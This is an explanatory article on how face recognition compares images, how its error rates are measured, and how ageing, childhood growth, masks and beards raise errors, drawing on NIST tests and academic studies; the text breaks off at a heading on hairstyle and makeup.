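# Face recognition in city surveillance and identity checks: errors when faces change, and the safeguards

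## How face recognition compares two images and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software measures how alike two images of faces are, so that its operator can judge whether they show the same person. Cities and their police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds, to identify faces recorded by cameras, and to check people who want to enter a building, log in to an account or collect a benefit. All of these uses compare a new image with an older one, such as a passport photo, a police custody photo or a selfie taken when someone opened an account. The face may have changed since the older image was taken.

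In the mid-1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at the company Panoramic Research built a system in which people marked landmarks on a photograph by hand and a computer compared 20 distances between them, such as the width of the mouth. Bledsoe already listed ageing among the things that made face recognition hard, along with lighting, expression and the tilt of the head. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the scientific bodies that advise the US government, traces the technology's development from Bledsoe's system to 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on hundreds of photos of each of 4,030 people. The network got much better results than the older methods, and the rest of the industry followed.

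### From image to decision

A detector first finds the face in the image, rotates and centres it, and shrinks it to a small square, typically between 112 by 112 and 256 by 256 pixels. Phone cameras take pictures of about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, so shrinking removes most of the detail, including pores, single hairs, and many of the small scars and moles that human examiners use to rule someone out.

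A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights, then turns the square into a template, a list of numbers that stands in for the face in every later step. The first layer weights and averages the pixels to bring out coarse patterns, and each later layer works on the patterns from the one before, until the last layer produces the list. Developers set the weights beforehand by running labelled photos through the network, sometimes of millions of people, until two photos of one person give similar lists and photos of two people give dissimilar ones. They train networks to ignore ageing, pose, lighting and sunglasses, and networks now do this far better than they did ten years ago, though not completely.

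Enrolment means storing a person's first reference image, or the template made from it. The new image that arrives later is called the probe. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of face recognition algorithms, point out that there is no standard for templates. Each company's network produces its own kind, so an operator who buys a newer algorithm has to recompute every template from the stored photos, and cannot do so if it kept only the templates.

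A short piece of code then compares the probe's template with the stored one and returns a similarity score. The exact method is usually a trade secret, but one common approach treats the two templates as arrows in a space with as many dimensions as the template has numbers, and takes the angle θ between them:

similarity score = cos θ = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two templates, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is close to 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when they are at right angles.

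In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and treats the two images as the same person only if the score reaches it. The system's owner chooses the threshold, often on the vendor's recommendation; the neural network does not produce it. The National Academies say the right choice depends on the images and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Why a similarity score is not a probability

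A score of 92 on a scale of 0 to 100 does not mean there is a 92% chance that two photos show the same person. Amazon's Rekognition uses a scale of 0 to 100, and AWS, the Amazon division that sells it, states that the software does not itself decide whether two faces match. Other developers use scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 19,000, or 0.6 to 0.9. Some developers' scores roughly follow a bell curve, while others' cluster at the two ends of the scale, with scores for different people at the bottom and scores for the same person at the top.

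Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the scores that four algorithms returned for the same two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart:

| Algorithm | Score | Different-person pairs that score at least this high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48% | failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | failed match |
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
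| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |

NEC's score of 0.562 is higher than Paravision's 0.4118 but is much weaker evidence of a match. A score can be interpreted only with the value in the third column, which testers must measure for each algorithm using many pairs of photos whose true identities are known.

Even then, the score is not the probability that the two images show the same person. That probability also depends on how likely this was before the comparison. It is high at an office door, where nearly everybody is who they claim to be, and low on a busy street, where hardly anybody is the person the police want. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a blurred photo of the right person can score as low against their passport picture as a sharp photo of a stranger.

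### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

Verification (1:1) checks whether a person is who they claim to be with a single comparison. In identification (1:N), there is no claimed identity to check, so the software compares one probe image with a gallery of N people and looks for the most similar.

Live facial recognition is a form of identification. Police mount a camera on a van or lamppost, and software compares each passer-by with a gallery called a watchlist. The British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes the routine in England and Wales, where at least 13 forces have used the technology. Officers draw up a watchlist for each operation. When a score reaches the threshold, the system sends the camera image and the watchlist image to an officer, who compares them and decides whether to approach the person. The system blurs everyone else's face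 and deletes their biometric data at once.

Retrospective facial recognition is also identification, but it happens after the event. All police forces in England and Wales use it, for thousands of searches a month. A trained operator takes an investigator's image from a CCTV camera, a doorbell, a dashcam or social media and searches it against the custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns the most similar photos, and the operator decides whether any of them shows the person. South Wales and Gwent police also have an app that falls between the two uses. An officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name, and the app searches a list of known people on the spot.

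Checks at doors, phones and public services are mostly verification. A phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner enrolled, and a passport gate compares the traveller with the photo in the passport. The person claims an identity by holding the phone or handing over the document, and one comparison tests that claim. Some checks that feel the same to the person are searches. Grother and colleagues describe departure gates at US airports that let passengers board without paper, and these run a 1:N search. People can't tell from the camera which kind of check is being run, but the two have different patterns of error.

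Searches also differ in whether they use a threshold. Some return only the faces that score above one, so they may return nobody. Others have no threshold and always return a candidate list, which ranks the most similar gallery faces for a human reviewer. Grother gives the example of a search whose eight best candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns one face. Without a threshold, it returns all eight, and it would have returned eight even if the person had never been in the gallery.

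Live use needs a threshold, because almost everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist and officers cannot look at a list of candidates for each of them. Criminal investigations usually do not use one, according to the National Academies, since a detective with a poor image would rather look through 50 weak candidates than get nothing. A system can also combine the two approaches by using a threshold that the investigator can lower. In Grother's sketch of the version sold by the company Clearview AI, the best scores are 43.1 and 42.8, so a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the investigator may then lower it to 42 and get two leads.

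Any setting that lets a search reliably report that a person is absent from the gallery also makes it worse at finding people who are present. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tries to address this problem by training a classifier on where the top-ranked person's other photos appear in the ranking, instead of relying on the top score alone. This is possible because galleries often hold several photos of each person.

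### The four error rates

A comparison can go wrong by rejecting the right person or by accepting the wrong one. Verification and identification each have a rate for both mistakes, which makes four. T is the threshold, N the number of people in the gallery and R the number of candidates that someone examines:

- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons that score below T ÷ all same-person comparisons
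- False match rate: FMR(T) = different-person comparisons that score T or more ÷ all different-person comparisons
- False negative identification rate, or miss rate: FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them among the top R candidates with a score of T or more ÷ all searches for people in the gallery
- False positive identification rate: FPIR(N, T) = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone with a score of T or more ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

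Each rate depends on the values of the letters in brackets, which follow the notation of NIST (2021). The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 1 − FNIR. Searches that always return a candidate list have T = 0, and their FPIR is 100% because every search for an absent person returns somebody. Whether returning a candidate leads to a mistake depends entirely on the human reviewer.

The denominators of FNMR and FNIR include only cases where the correct answer was "yes", and those of FMR and FPIR only cases where it was "no". A tester therefore has to know the correct answer for each pair of images, which is easy in a laboratory with labelled photos and hard on a street. Grother and colleagues remark that in tests in real operation, you don't know who the impostors are and may never find out.

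Some failures happen before any comparison and appear in none of the four rates. The camera may not get a picture, or the software may find no usable face in it. Designers can move errors in and out of this category. A camera that rejects bad pictures has a higher failure-to-capture rate and a lower FNMR than one that accepts everything.

### What "99.5% accurate" leaves out

Vendors like to quote a single accuracy figure, and Grother and colleagues use "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate" as an example of a claim that needs questioning. If it means that a search put the right person at the top of the list, or somewhere in the top 50, readers also need to know the length of the list and the size of the gallery. Even then, the figure doesn't cover searches for people who are not in the gallery. If it means that the system let in 99.5% of genuine users, readers need the false match rate at the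 same threshold, because any system can let in 100% of genuine users if its threshold is low enough to let in everyone.

A third meaning of accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is the worst. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a police camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. Software that never raised an alert would be right about the other 9,950, and so would be 99.5% accurate.

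A usable claim gives N, the FPIR and the FNIR together, as in this example from the NIST tests. For a gallery of 1.6 million people, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for absent people return someone, the miss rate of Rank One Computing's algorithms fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023. Such figures still depend on the photos. The National Academies report that the leading 2023 algorithms return the correct entry in 99.9% of searches against 12 million people's mugshots, but those are standardised photos of people facing the camera, and the figure covers only people who were in the database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 for cooperative checks such as unlocking a phone or verifying a passport, and warns that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and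 harder to measure.

### What a changed face does to the error rates

The numbers in this example are invented. Scores for two photos of the same person follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.08. Scores for photos of two different people follow a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.10. The threshold is 0.50.

The threshold is then (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.08 = 2.5 standard deviations below the same-person mean. About 0.6% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the FNMR is about 0.6%. The threshold is also (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.10 = 4.5 standard deviations above the different-person mean, which gives an FMR of about 1 in 294,000.

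If the faces change, through ageing for example, and the same-person mean drops to 0.62, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations below the new mean. The FNMR rises to 6.7%, so about eleven times as many people are wrongly rejected. Comparisons between strangers are unaffected. If the operator responds to complaints by lowering the threshold by the same 0.08, to 0.42, the FNMR returns to 0.6%, but the threshold is now only 3.7 standard deviations above the different-person mean.

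| | Threshold | FNMR | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces as enrolled | 0.50 | 0.6% | 1 in 294,000 |
| Changed faces | 0.50 | 6.7% | 1 in 294,000 |
| Changed faces, lower threshold | 0.42 | 0.6% | 1 in 9,300 |

False matches have increased about 32-fold. Changes in appearance cause missed matches directly, and they cause false matches indirectly when an operator lowers the threshold to recover the missed matches. Because the lower threshold applies to everyone the camera captures, people whose appearance hasn't changed can also be falsely matched.

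The same two curves show why a score is not a probability. With the original means, a score of 0.45 is about 28 times as likely to come from a same-person pair as from a different-person pair. At a door where 99 people in 100 are who they claim to be, someone who scores 0.45 has a 99.96% probability of being genuine, but the system refuses them because its threshold is 0.50. If only one comparison in a thousand is between images of the same person, a pair that scores 0.45 has about a 3% probability of showing the same person.

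Searches make the trade-off harsher, because each probe meets the whole gallery. If the software compares the probe with every entry and the comparisons are independent, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 10,000 people in the gallery, a threshold of 0.50 gives an FPIR of about 3.3%, and a threshold of 0.42 gives 66%. With a million people, even the 0.50 threshold returns a stranger in 97% of searches for someone who isn't there. To get back to 3.3%, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 0.59, a small increase for a gallery a hundred times larger. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest person in a group of 10,000 is taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000, but not by much. At 0.59, however, the system misses about 35% of people whose faces have changed since enrollment, compared with about 8.5% of those whose faces haven't.

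Real scores are less tidy than two bell curves. Some search algorithms do not compare the probe with each entry in turn, and a few of these keep the false positive rate steadier than the formula suggests. Identical twins, about 0.4% of US births, score so high against each other that no usable threshold separates them. The curve for strangers can also shift. Grother shows that both the FNMR and the FMR rise as a head turns away from the camera, and that pairs of strangers score high when images are only 32 by 24 pixels, so a bad enough picture can add false matches at the same threshold. Ageing and injury do not seem to have this effect. The National Academies list them among the main causes of false negatives and attribute false positives mostly to people who look alike, especially relatives.

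## Ageing: errors that grow with the years since the reference photo

Children's faces change mainly because their skulls grow. The jaw and nose lengthen, the eyes take up a smaller share of the face, and round cheeks thin out. Growth speeds up in the early teens and is mostly finished by the early twenties. After that, the face changes more slowly, mostly in the soft tissue. Skin loses its elasticity, cheeks sink, and the eyelids and the tip of the nose droop. In old age the jawbone shrinks as well, especially in people who have lost their teeth.

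A face recognition network works on a small square image, so fine wrinkles probably affect its results less than these changes in shape. It learns to ignore the kinds of change that appear in its training photos, but photos of one person taken decades apart are scarce. FG-NET, an early research collection, covers only 82 people, and the larger MORPH has only about 300 people with at least five photos spread over five years or more. Ageing that the network has not learned to ignore moves the new template away from the stored one, which lowers the same-person score.

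### Age and ageing

Age, meaning how old a person is, is easily confused with ageing, the time between the two images being compared. Grother (2014) reported a NIST test with a gallery of 19,972 visa photos and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, in which miss rates ranged from 2% to 80% across age groups. But the babies' photos were 1.6 years apart on average and those of four- to eight-year-olds 3.0 years apart, so the groups differed in ageing as well as in age. A fairer test compares people of different ages over the same interval.

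Even that can't fully separate the effect of the interval from the effect of the person's age, because age in the new photo is always age at enrolment plus the interval. If a search misses someone who enrolled at 50 and is now 65, the cause could be 15 years of change or something that makes 65-year-old faces hard to match at any interval. Old photos also tend to come from old cameras. Grother gives the resolution of passport images from 2004 to 2016 as 0.3 megapixels, so errors in a test on old passport photos may reflect the cameras as well as ageing.

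### How fast same-person scores fall

Later work on adults builds on a 2018 study by Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain of Michigan State University. They used two sets of custody photos: 147,784 images of 18,007 people from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, and 82,450 images of 9,572 people from the Michigan State Police. Each person had an average of eight or nine photos, taken over about nine years. More than 80% of the people were men, and all were adults.

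Best-Rowden and Jain ran the photos through two commercial algorithms and fitted a mixed-effects model to the scores. In its simplest form it is

score = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) × t + error

where t is the number of years since person i's enrolment. β₀ is the average starting score and β₁ the average change per year. The terms b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ let person i start higher or lower than average and change faster or slower.

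The personal terms matter because people's photos don't cover the same years. In an invented example, one person scores 0.60 after one year and 0.58 after three, while another scores 0.80 after 11 years and 0.78 after 13. Both lose 0.01 a year, but a single straight line through all four points rises by about 0.019 a year, as if ageing improved the match. Grother uses iris measurements to warn against the same mistake.

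In the Michigan study, scores fell as the reference photos aged, but the algorithms could still recognise 99% of people for up to about six years at a false match rate of 0.01%. Those algorithms are now about ten years old, so the six-year figure is weak evidence about current software.

Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) kept the camera constant in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*. The BEZ is a centre on a German university campus where the university and the Federal Office for Information Security test biometric systems. Between June 2022 and February 2025, the team photographed 492 adults with an average age of about 31, many of them repeatedly, in a studio with fixed lighting. The analysis used 2,476 frontal images and five algorithms, two of them commercial.

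One of the commercial algorithms gave same-person pairs an average score of 0.9885 on a scale of 0 to 1, and different-person pairs 0.055. At a threshold of 0.755, it rejected no same-person pairs, and its only false matches were 24 comparisons between identical twins. The average drop from the enrolment score was 0.0093 in the first year, 0.0149 in the second and 0.0155 in the third.

Some of that drop isn't due to ageing. The starting score comes from comparing the enrolment image with itself, so any second photo scores lower, even one taken the following day. Scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period. At least a quarter of the first-year values are exactly zero, presumably because they include the enrolment images' comparisons with themselves. Without those zeros, the first-year drop would be at least 0.0124, leaving very little further decline in years two and three.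 The team fitted one line through everyone's points, without allowing for differences between people. They had 1,333 comparisons for the first year but only 264 for the third.

Ageing hardly matters for a good commercial algorithm comparing studio photos of young adults taken less than three years apart. It affected the open-source algorithms more. Schulz and colleagues say the decline they measured fits the European Union's renewal rules for ID cards, but those cards can last ten years and the data cover less than three.

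Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, measured the change in the template itself. Some smart cards hold a template as a short string of bits, because a card's small chip can compare two strings quickly by counting the positions where they differ. The three researchers converted about 16,000 photos from AgeDB, a public collection with checked ages, into strings of 64 and 128 bits. For each of 566 people with photos at three or more ages, they fitted a separate line:

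number of differing bits = a + b × years between the photos

The median person's template drifted by 1.36 bits per decade for a 64-bit template (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.66) and by 2.57 bits for a 128-bit template (2.05 to 3.14). These figures come from the paper's results, but its introduction gives 1.06 and 2.27.

Ganmati and colleagues' conclusion that shorter templates are more stable holds only if both lengths must meet the same limit on differing bits, and an operator would normally allow a longer string more of them. The drift is almost the same as a share of length, 2.1% and 2.0%, and the longer templates made fewer errors in every age group. The paper's text also puts the highest error rate in the over-50s, but its table shows the lowest there. Its acceptance rates can't be right either, because they mean the system accepts fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a setting that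 lets in 1% of strangers, which is worse than guessing. The slopes are the useful part, and they suggest a slow, steady drift in adults.

### Why a straight line is a bad forecast

Extending such a slope to the threshold doesn't reliably show how long a photo will last. In the BEZ figures, the average same-person score was 0.2335 above the threshold. It would take about 40 years to reach the threshold at the pace of decline between the first and second years, but nearly 400 at the pace between the second and third. Schulz and colleagues call their own extrapolation cautious and hypothetical, and it can't determine when anyone needs a new photo.

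Even a perfectly steady fall in scores does not produce a steady rise in errors. In the invented example from the previous section, same-person scores averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold was 0.50. Suppose the average falls by 0.008 a year:

| Years since enrolment | Average same-person score | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 6.7% |
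| 15 | 0.58 | 15.9% |
| 20 | 0.54 | 30.9% |

The error rate rises by less than two percentage points in the first five years after the reference photo and by 15 points in the last five. An operator who extrapolated in a straight line from the first five years would expect an error rate of about 7% after 20 years.

People also age at different speeds, and those whose faces change fastest cause a disproportionate share of the errors. If the yearly fall in score varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.004, the FNMR after ten years is 9.0% instead of 6.7%, although the average score is the same. This is another reason to estimate a separate slope for each person, since an average slope doesn't show which people the system will reject first.

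A slope measured at one stage of life can't be assumed to apply to another. Ganmati and colleagues say that their lines may not fit adolescence and late life, when faces may change at a different pace. The custody photos covered people aged 18 and over, and the BEZ study mostly covered young adults. None of these three studies shows how long a photo of a 13-year-old stays useful.

### NIST's tests at ten years and more

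In March 2020, NIST added a time-lapse test to its one-to-many evaluation, using photos up to 18 years apart, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision joins podium for mugshot and webcam biometric accuracy*. Misses rose with the time between the two photos.

The most detailed later test uses photos from US border control. The gallery holds 1.6 million people, with equal numbers of each sex and age group. The 3.8 million searches are spread evenly by sex, age group and time between photos, which ranges from 10 to 15 years. NIST can therefore compare a teenager and a 50-year-old over the same interval, which was not possible in the 2014 test.

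Among people enrolled in the test's youngest age band, over 12 and up to 15, an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males in searches ten years later. By then they were in their early to mid twenties. Applying these rates to ten-year-old photos in general would greatly exaggerate the problem for adults. Grother and colleagues write that face recognition "fails often" between the ages of 12 and 22 and "fails rarely" between 22 and 32.

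Grother gives no threshold for the two rates, so the rates don't show how many of the missed people a human reviewer might have found further down a candidate list. In a search without a threshold, ageing only moves the right person down the list, and the search fails when they are no longer on it.

Searches were most accurate for people who enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Men were easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years, which is consistent with boys' faces changing more than girls' during puberty. The miss rate of a 2023 algorithm from Panasonic rose only slowly as the reference photo aged from 10 to 15 years. So for an adult, a 15-year-old photo is only slightly worse than a 10-year-old one, while for a child most of the loss in accuracy happens within the first ten years. Grother compares one algorithm each from Clearview AI, NEC and IDEMIA, and concludes that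 some algorithms are much better than others.

NIST also ranks algorithms separately on old photos, with one category for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and another for border photos taken at least ten years apart. In February 2023 NEC led the mugshot category and CloudWalk the border one, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA led on ordinary mugshots, finding 99.88% of people in a gallery of 12 million. An agency that holds many old photos could therefore choose the wrong product if it looks only at the main ranking.

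A month later, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the company's algorithm missed 6.82% of people in the border category when the photos were taken ten or more years apart and the gallery held 1.6 million, more than 50 times IDEMIA's 0.12% on ordinary mugshots. Ageing does not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different companies and border photos are worse than mugshots. Still, the gap shows that a headline accuracy figure is a poor guide to performance on old photos.

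IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm had cut errors by more than 40% compared with its 2025 submission when NIST searched border photos against visa photos, but that figure doesn't separate out old photos. Grother's June 2026 charts of ageing in border photos still used algorithms from 2023 and 2024.

### Children

For children under three, even a few months is a long time. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, photographed 30 children in up to seven sessions over about 24 months, which produced 630 images. They tested four widely used open models and set the threshold for an FMR of 0.1%, a loose setting compared with the one in a million common in NIST's tests of adults. Within a single session every model accepted more than 90% of genuine pairs. Across sessions the results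 were far worse. The table gives the FNMR of MagFace, the best model overall, by the child's age in the first photo:

| Age at first photo | Up to 4 months later | 8 to 12 months later | 20 to 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 months | 69.3% | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| 1 to 1½ years | 56.7% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 2½ to 3 years | 35.3% | 35.9% | 48.9% |

The rows show the effect of time since the reference photo, and the columns show the effect of the child's age when it was taken. Both effects are large. A system that enrolled newborns in a hospital and checked them again within four months would reject about seven in ten of them, and it would reject more than a third of even the oldest toddlers. For these toddlers the error rate hardly changes in the first year and then climbs, which is another reason not to extrapolate early results in a straight line.

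The study had only thirty children, most of them white. The table splits them by age, so some of its figures may come from only a handful of children and could change a lot with a different group. The children also cried, moved and looked away, so some of the errors across sessions come from pose and expression. The photos were from a good camera, though, and a clinic or a police force would probably do no better. A training method meant to remove the effect of age from the templates cut the FNMR for the oldest group after 20 to 24 months from 48.9% to 36.4%, but Hossain and colleagues tested it on only a fifth of the children, about six.

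Young children are also harder to tell apart. Hossain and colleagues list similarity between infants as one cause of their results, and Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to accept the wrong person among children under 13 because their distinct features may not have fully developed. Lowering the threshold to avoid rejecting children would therefore let in more strangers than the same change would among adults.

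Most of childhood falls between the toddlers in this study and the 12-year-olds who are the youngest people in NIST's border test. Grother's 2014 figures cover those years, but the software he tested is long out of date. A city that wants to use face recognition for school meals or children's travel passes, or to look for a child who went missing years ago, has little current evidence. For missing children, Hossain and colleagues suggest using the software only to produce leads for a person to check.

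### Have newer algorithms solved ageing?

There is strong evidence that face recognition algorithms now tolerate ageing in adults better than they used to. Recent algorithms strongly match the John Lennon photos that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match. NIST found in November 2018 that at least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013. At a false match rate of one in a million, the false non-match rate of Rank One Computing's algorithms fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. These rates cover all the pairs in the test, whether the reference photo was old or recent, but such a fall would be hard to achieve without better tolerance of ageing.

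Grother also put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with photos of himself from other years. When he used a driving licence photo from 2021, taken 17 years after the portrait, current algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score. However, the test covers only one man, who was an adult in both photos, and some of his other pictures still produced a weak match or none.

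In his talk *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, Grother says a search will succeed every time if several conditions hold. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, the person must be in the gallery, the image must be unmanipulated and reasonably good, and the stored photo must be no more than "X years old", where he doesn't specify X. *Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of the same meeting, likewise reports accuracy of about 100% only for recent images. X can't be a single number, because the 2024 results suggest that it is well over ten years for most people who enrolled at 35 and well under ten for many who enrolled at 13. Grother's list of remaining errors includes long-term ageing and children, along with very poor images and injury.

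Progress on the easy tests has also slowed. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk by a scientist at ROC (formerly Rank One), showed that the accuracy of the best algorithms on one-to-one mugshot comparisons had barely changed in three years. Klare suspects that the remaining errors come from twins, bad images and mislabelled photos, which would mean that the mugshot test has little left to measure. Error rates on harder images were still falling, by about 1.5-fold in three years for border photos matched against visa photos. Klare gives no separate results for ageing, so the flat mugshot score doesn't show that ageing has stopped causing errors or that progress on it has stopped.

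Better algorithms help the public only once they are installed. Grother lists legacy algorithms as a risk and advises agencies to write regular upgrades into their contracts. NIST's rankings don't show which agencies run outdated software, because NIST tests the algorithms developers submit, not the ones police forces and benefit offices have installed. A vendor's top place in the 2026 table therefore doesn't show how well the software a customer bought from it in 2016 performs. The customer has to find out which version is running and when the vendor last recomputed the templates.

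Upgrading the algorithm is usually the cheapest way to match adults to old photos, because it improves every comparison as long as the operator kept the photos. Smart cards that store only a template have to be replaced first. Even a 2024 algorithm failed to find roughly one in five people who had enrolled as children ten years earlier, so a newer photo is more reliable for them.

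## Other changes: masks, hair, cosmetics, injury, surgery and gender transition

A mask makes a face differ from its reference photo in a second, a beard in weeks and hormone therapy in months, while ageing takes years. Masks, scarves, glasses, beards and long hair hide part of the face from the network. Makeup, tattoos and skin conditions leave the whole face in view but change its colours, edges and shading. Surgery, injury, weight change, pregnancy and hormone therapy change its shape. The evidence on these changes is very uneven. NIST tested masks on 6.2 million photos, while the main dataset on hormone therapy covers 38 people.

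### Masks

A surgical mask hides the nose, mouth, cheeks and chin but leaves the eyes, brows and forehead visible. The network still processes the whole square image, so part of the template describes the mask instead of the face.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 algorithms that developers had sent to NIST before the pandemic. They used software to draw masks onto webcam photos of travellers crossing the US border, and each algorithm compared these with unmasked photos from applications for immigration benefits. The test resembles checking a masked traveller at a passport gate.

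At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people without masks. With the largest mask, which hid about 70% of the face, they rejected about 5%, or about 17 times as many. Other algorithms that rejected under 1% of bare faces rejected between 20% and 50% of masked ones. In slides, NIST (2020) compared two pre-pandemic algorithms on a typical mask. The false rejection rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4% for one and from 1% to 43% for the other, so products with similar error rates on bare faces can have very different rates on masked ones.

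If a gate rejects someone because of a bad pose or expression, they can usually get through by trying again. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help a person in a mask, because the algorithm is likely to fail in the same way. False matches became slightly rarer with masks, usually by less than a factor of two, so wearing a mask at the gate does not make it easier for a stranger to get through.

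By November 2020 developers had submitted 65 newer algorithms, and Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, repeated the test. A few developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten, but the median rate had fallen by only about 25%. The best algorithms still rejected between 2.4% and 5% of masked people, about as many as the best algorithms of mid-2017 had rejected without masks. The table shows how many times higher the median algorithm's FNMR was with a mask than without one:

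| Top of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms from after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Typical position on the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

Masks that cover only the mouth and chin multiply the errors, and masks that also cover the nose multiply them again. Ngan and colleagues therefore suggest that people could be asked at some checks to lower their masks briefly to just below the nose. Wide masks caused more errors than round ones, and many algorithms did worse with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, for reasons NIST could not identify.

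The second test also covered people who wear a mask in both photos, such as a passenger photographed at check-in and again at the gate. Many algorithms then wrongly rejected fewer people, but most also falsely matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. A setting meant to let in one stranger in 100,000 would let in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. This is probably because both templates partly describe a mask, and masks look alike. Two algorithms, from IDEMIA and Pensees, kept the false match rate about constant for every combination of masked and unmasked photos, so developers can avoid the problem.

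These results come from photos on which software drew plain-coloured masks, fitted to each face. Real masks fit badly, have patterns and can disrupt a camera's exposure. The people were mostly looking at the camera, and NIST ran only one-to-one comparisons. The figures therefore give at best a rough idea of how well a search would identify masked people in a crowd.

NIST kept its mask ranking going after 2020. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* reports 263 submissions, with the company's own algorithm third for masked probes. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026) suggests that masks still need special treatment. On its 100,000 pairs of masked faces, general-purpose networks lost much of their accuracy, while networks designed for masks did far better. That is too few pairs to show how the networks perform at the very low false match rates that border agencies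 use.

In 2020 Ngan and colleagues suggested that software could detect a mask and then compare only the area around the eyes. *MGFace* (2026) describes such a mask detector, which can be added to existing networks. In ArcFace, a widely used open network, it added 33,090 weights to the existing 25.6 million and correctly sorted 97.9% of photos into masked and unmasked. At that accuracy, about one photo in 50 would still go to the wrong kind of comparison.

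Researchers have studied glasses and scarves much less. The NIST mask tests did not measure the effect of glasses. When Grother searched for his old portrait using a photo of himself in sunglasses, the system still found it with a high score, but this was only one photo of one person.

### Beards

Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* that a border officer can ask a traveller to take off a mask but not to shave. They then measure how beards affect recognition scores. Earlier studies had sorted photos only by whether the man had facial hair, and their results conflicted. Two from 2003 and 2004 found that accuracy improved when one of the photos showed facial hair, and a 2019 test found that five neural networks handled most facial hair.

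Ozturk and colleagues trained software to mark facial hair in photos and ran it on 91,521 mugshot-style photos of 17,674 men from the MORPH collection. They then compared the photos with ArcFace and AdaFace, another open network. The more the size of the beard differed between two photos of the same man, the lower the score. For white men, the average score was 0.67 when the man was clean-shaven in one photo and a beard filled more than 10% of the other, and 0.74 when beards filled more than 15% of both.

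Beards also affect comparisons between strangers. The next table gives false matches per 10,000 comparisons of different men. The columns headed "one threshold" use the same threshold for every pair, and the others use a separate threshold for each row:

| Pair of photos | White men, one threshold | White men, separate thresholds | Black men, one threshold | Black men, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
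| Both clean-shaven | 1.28 | 1.03 | 2.55 | 0.97 |
| One clean-shaven, one large beard | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 1.04 |
| Both with very large beards | 10.01 | 1.21 | 3.61 | 0.96 |

Beards affect face recognition much like masks do. Strangers look more alike when both have beards and less alike when only one does. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reports a milder version of this pattern among four demographic groups of men. Pairs of strangers who both had chin beards falsely matched about 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as pairs in which only one did.

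In each section of the table, separate thresholds nearly remove the differences, but they depend on software that can measure a beard. Even people find this hard. When two people marked the same 200 photos by hand, the areas they marked overlapped by only 78%. The drop in same-person scores caused few rejections because ArcFace separated same-person from different-person pairs almost perfectly in these good, evenly lit photos. Ozturk and colleagues say that they would need more same-person pairs to measure the rejections properly. The same drop could cause more rejections with blurred CCTV images, where scores start lower.

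### Hairstyle, makeup and the gap between women and men

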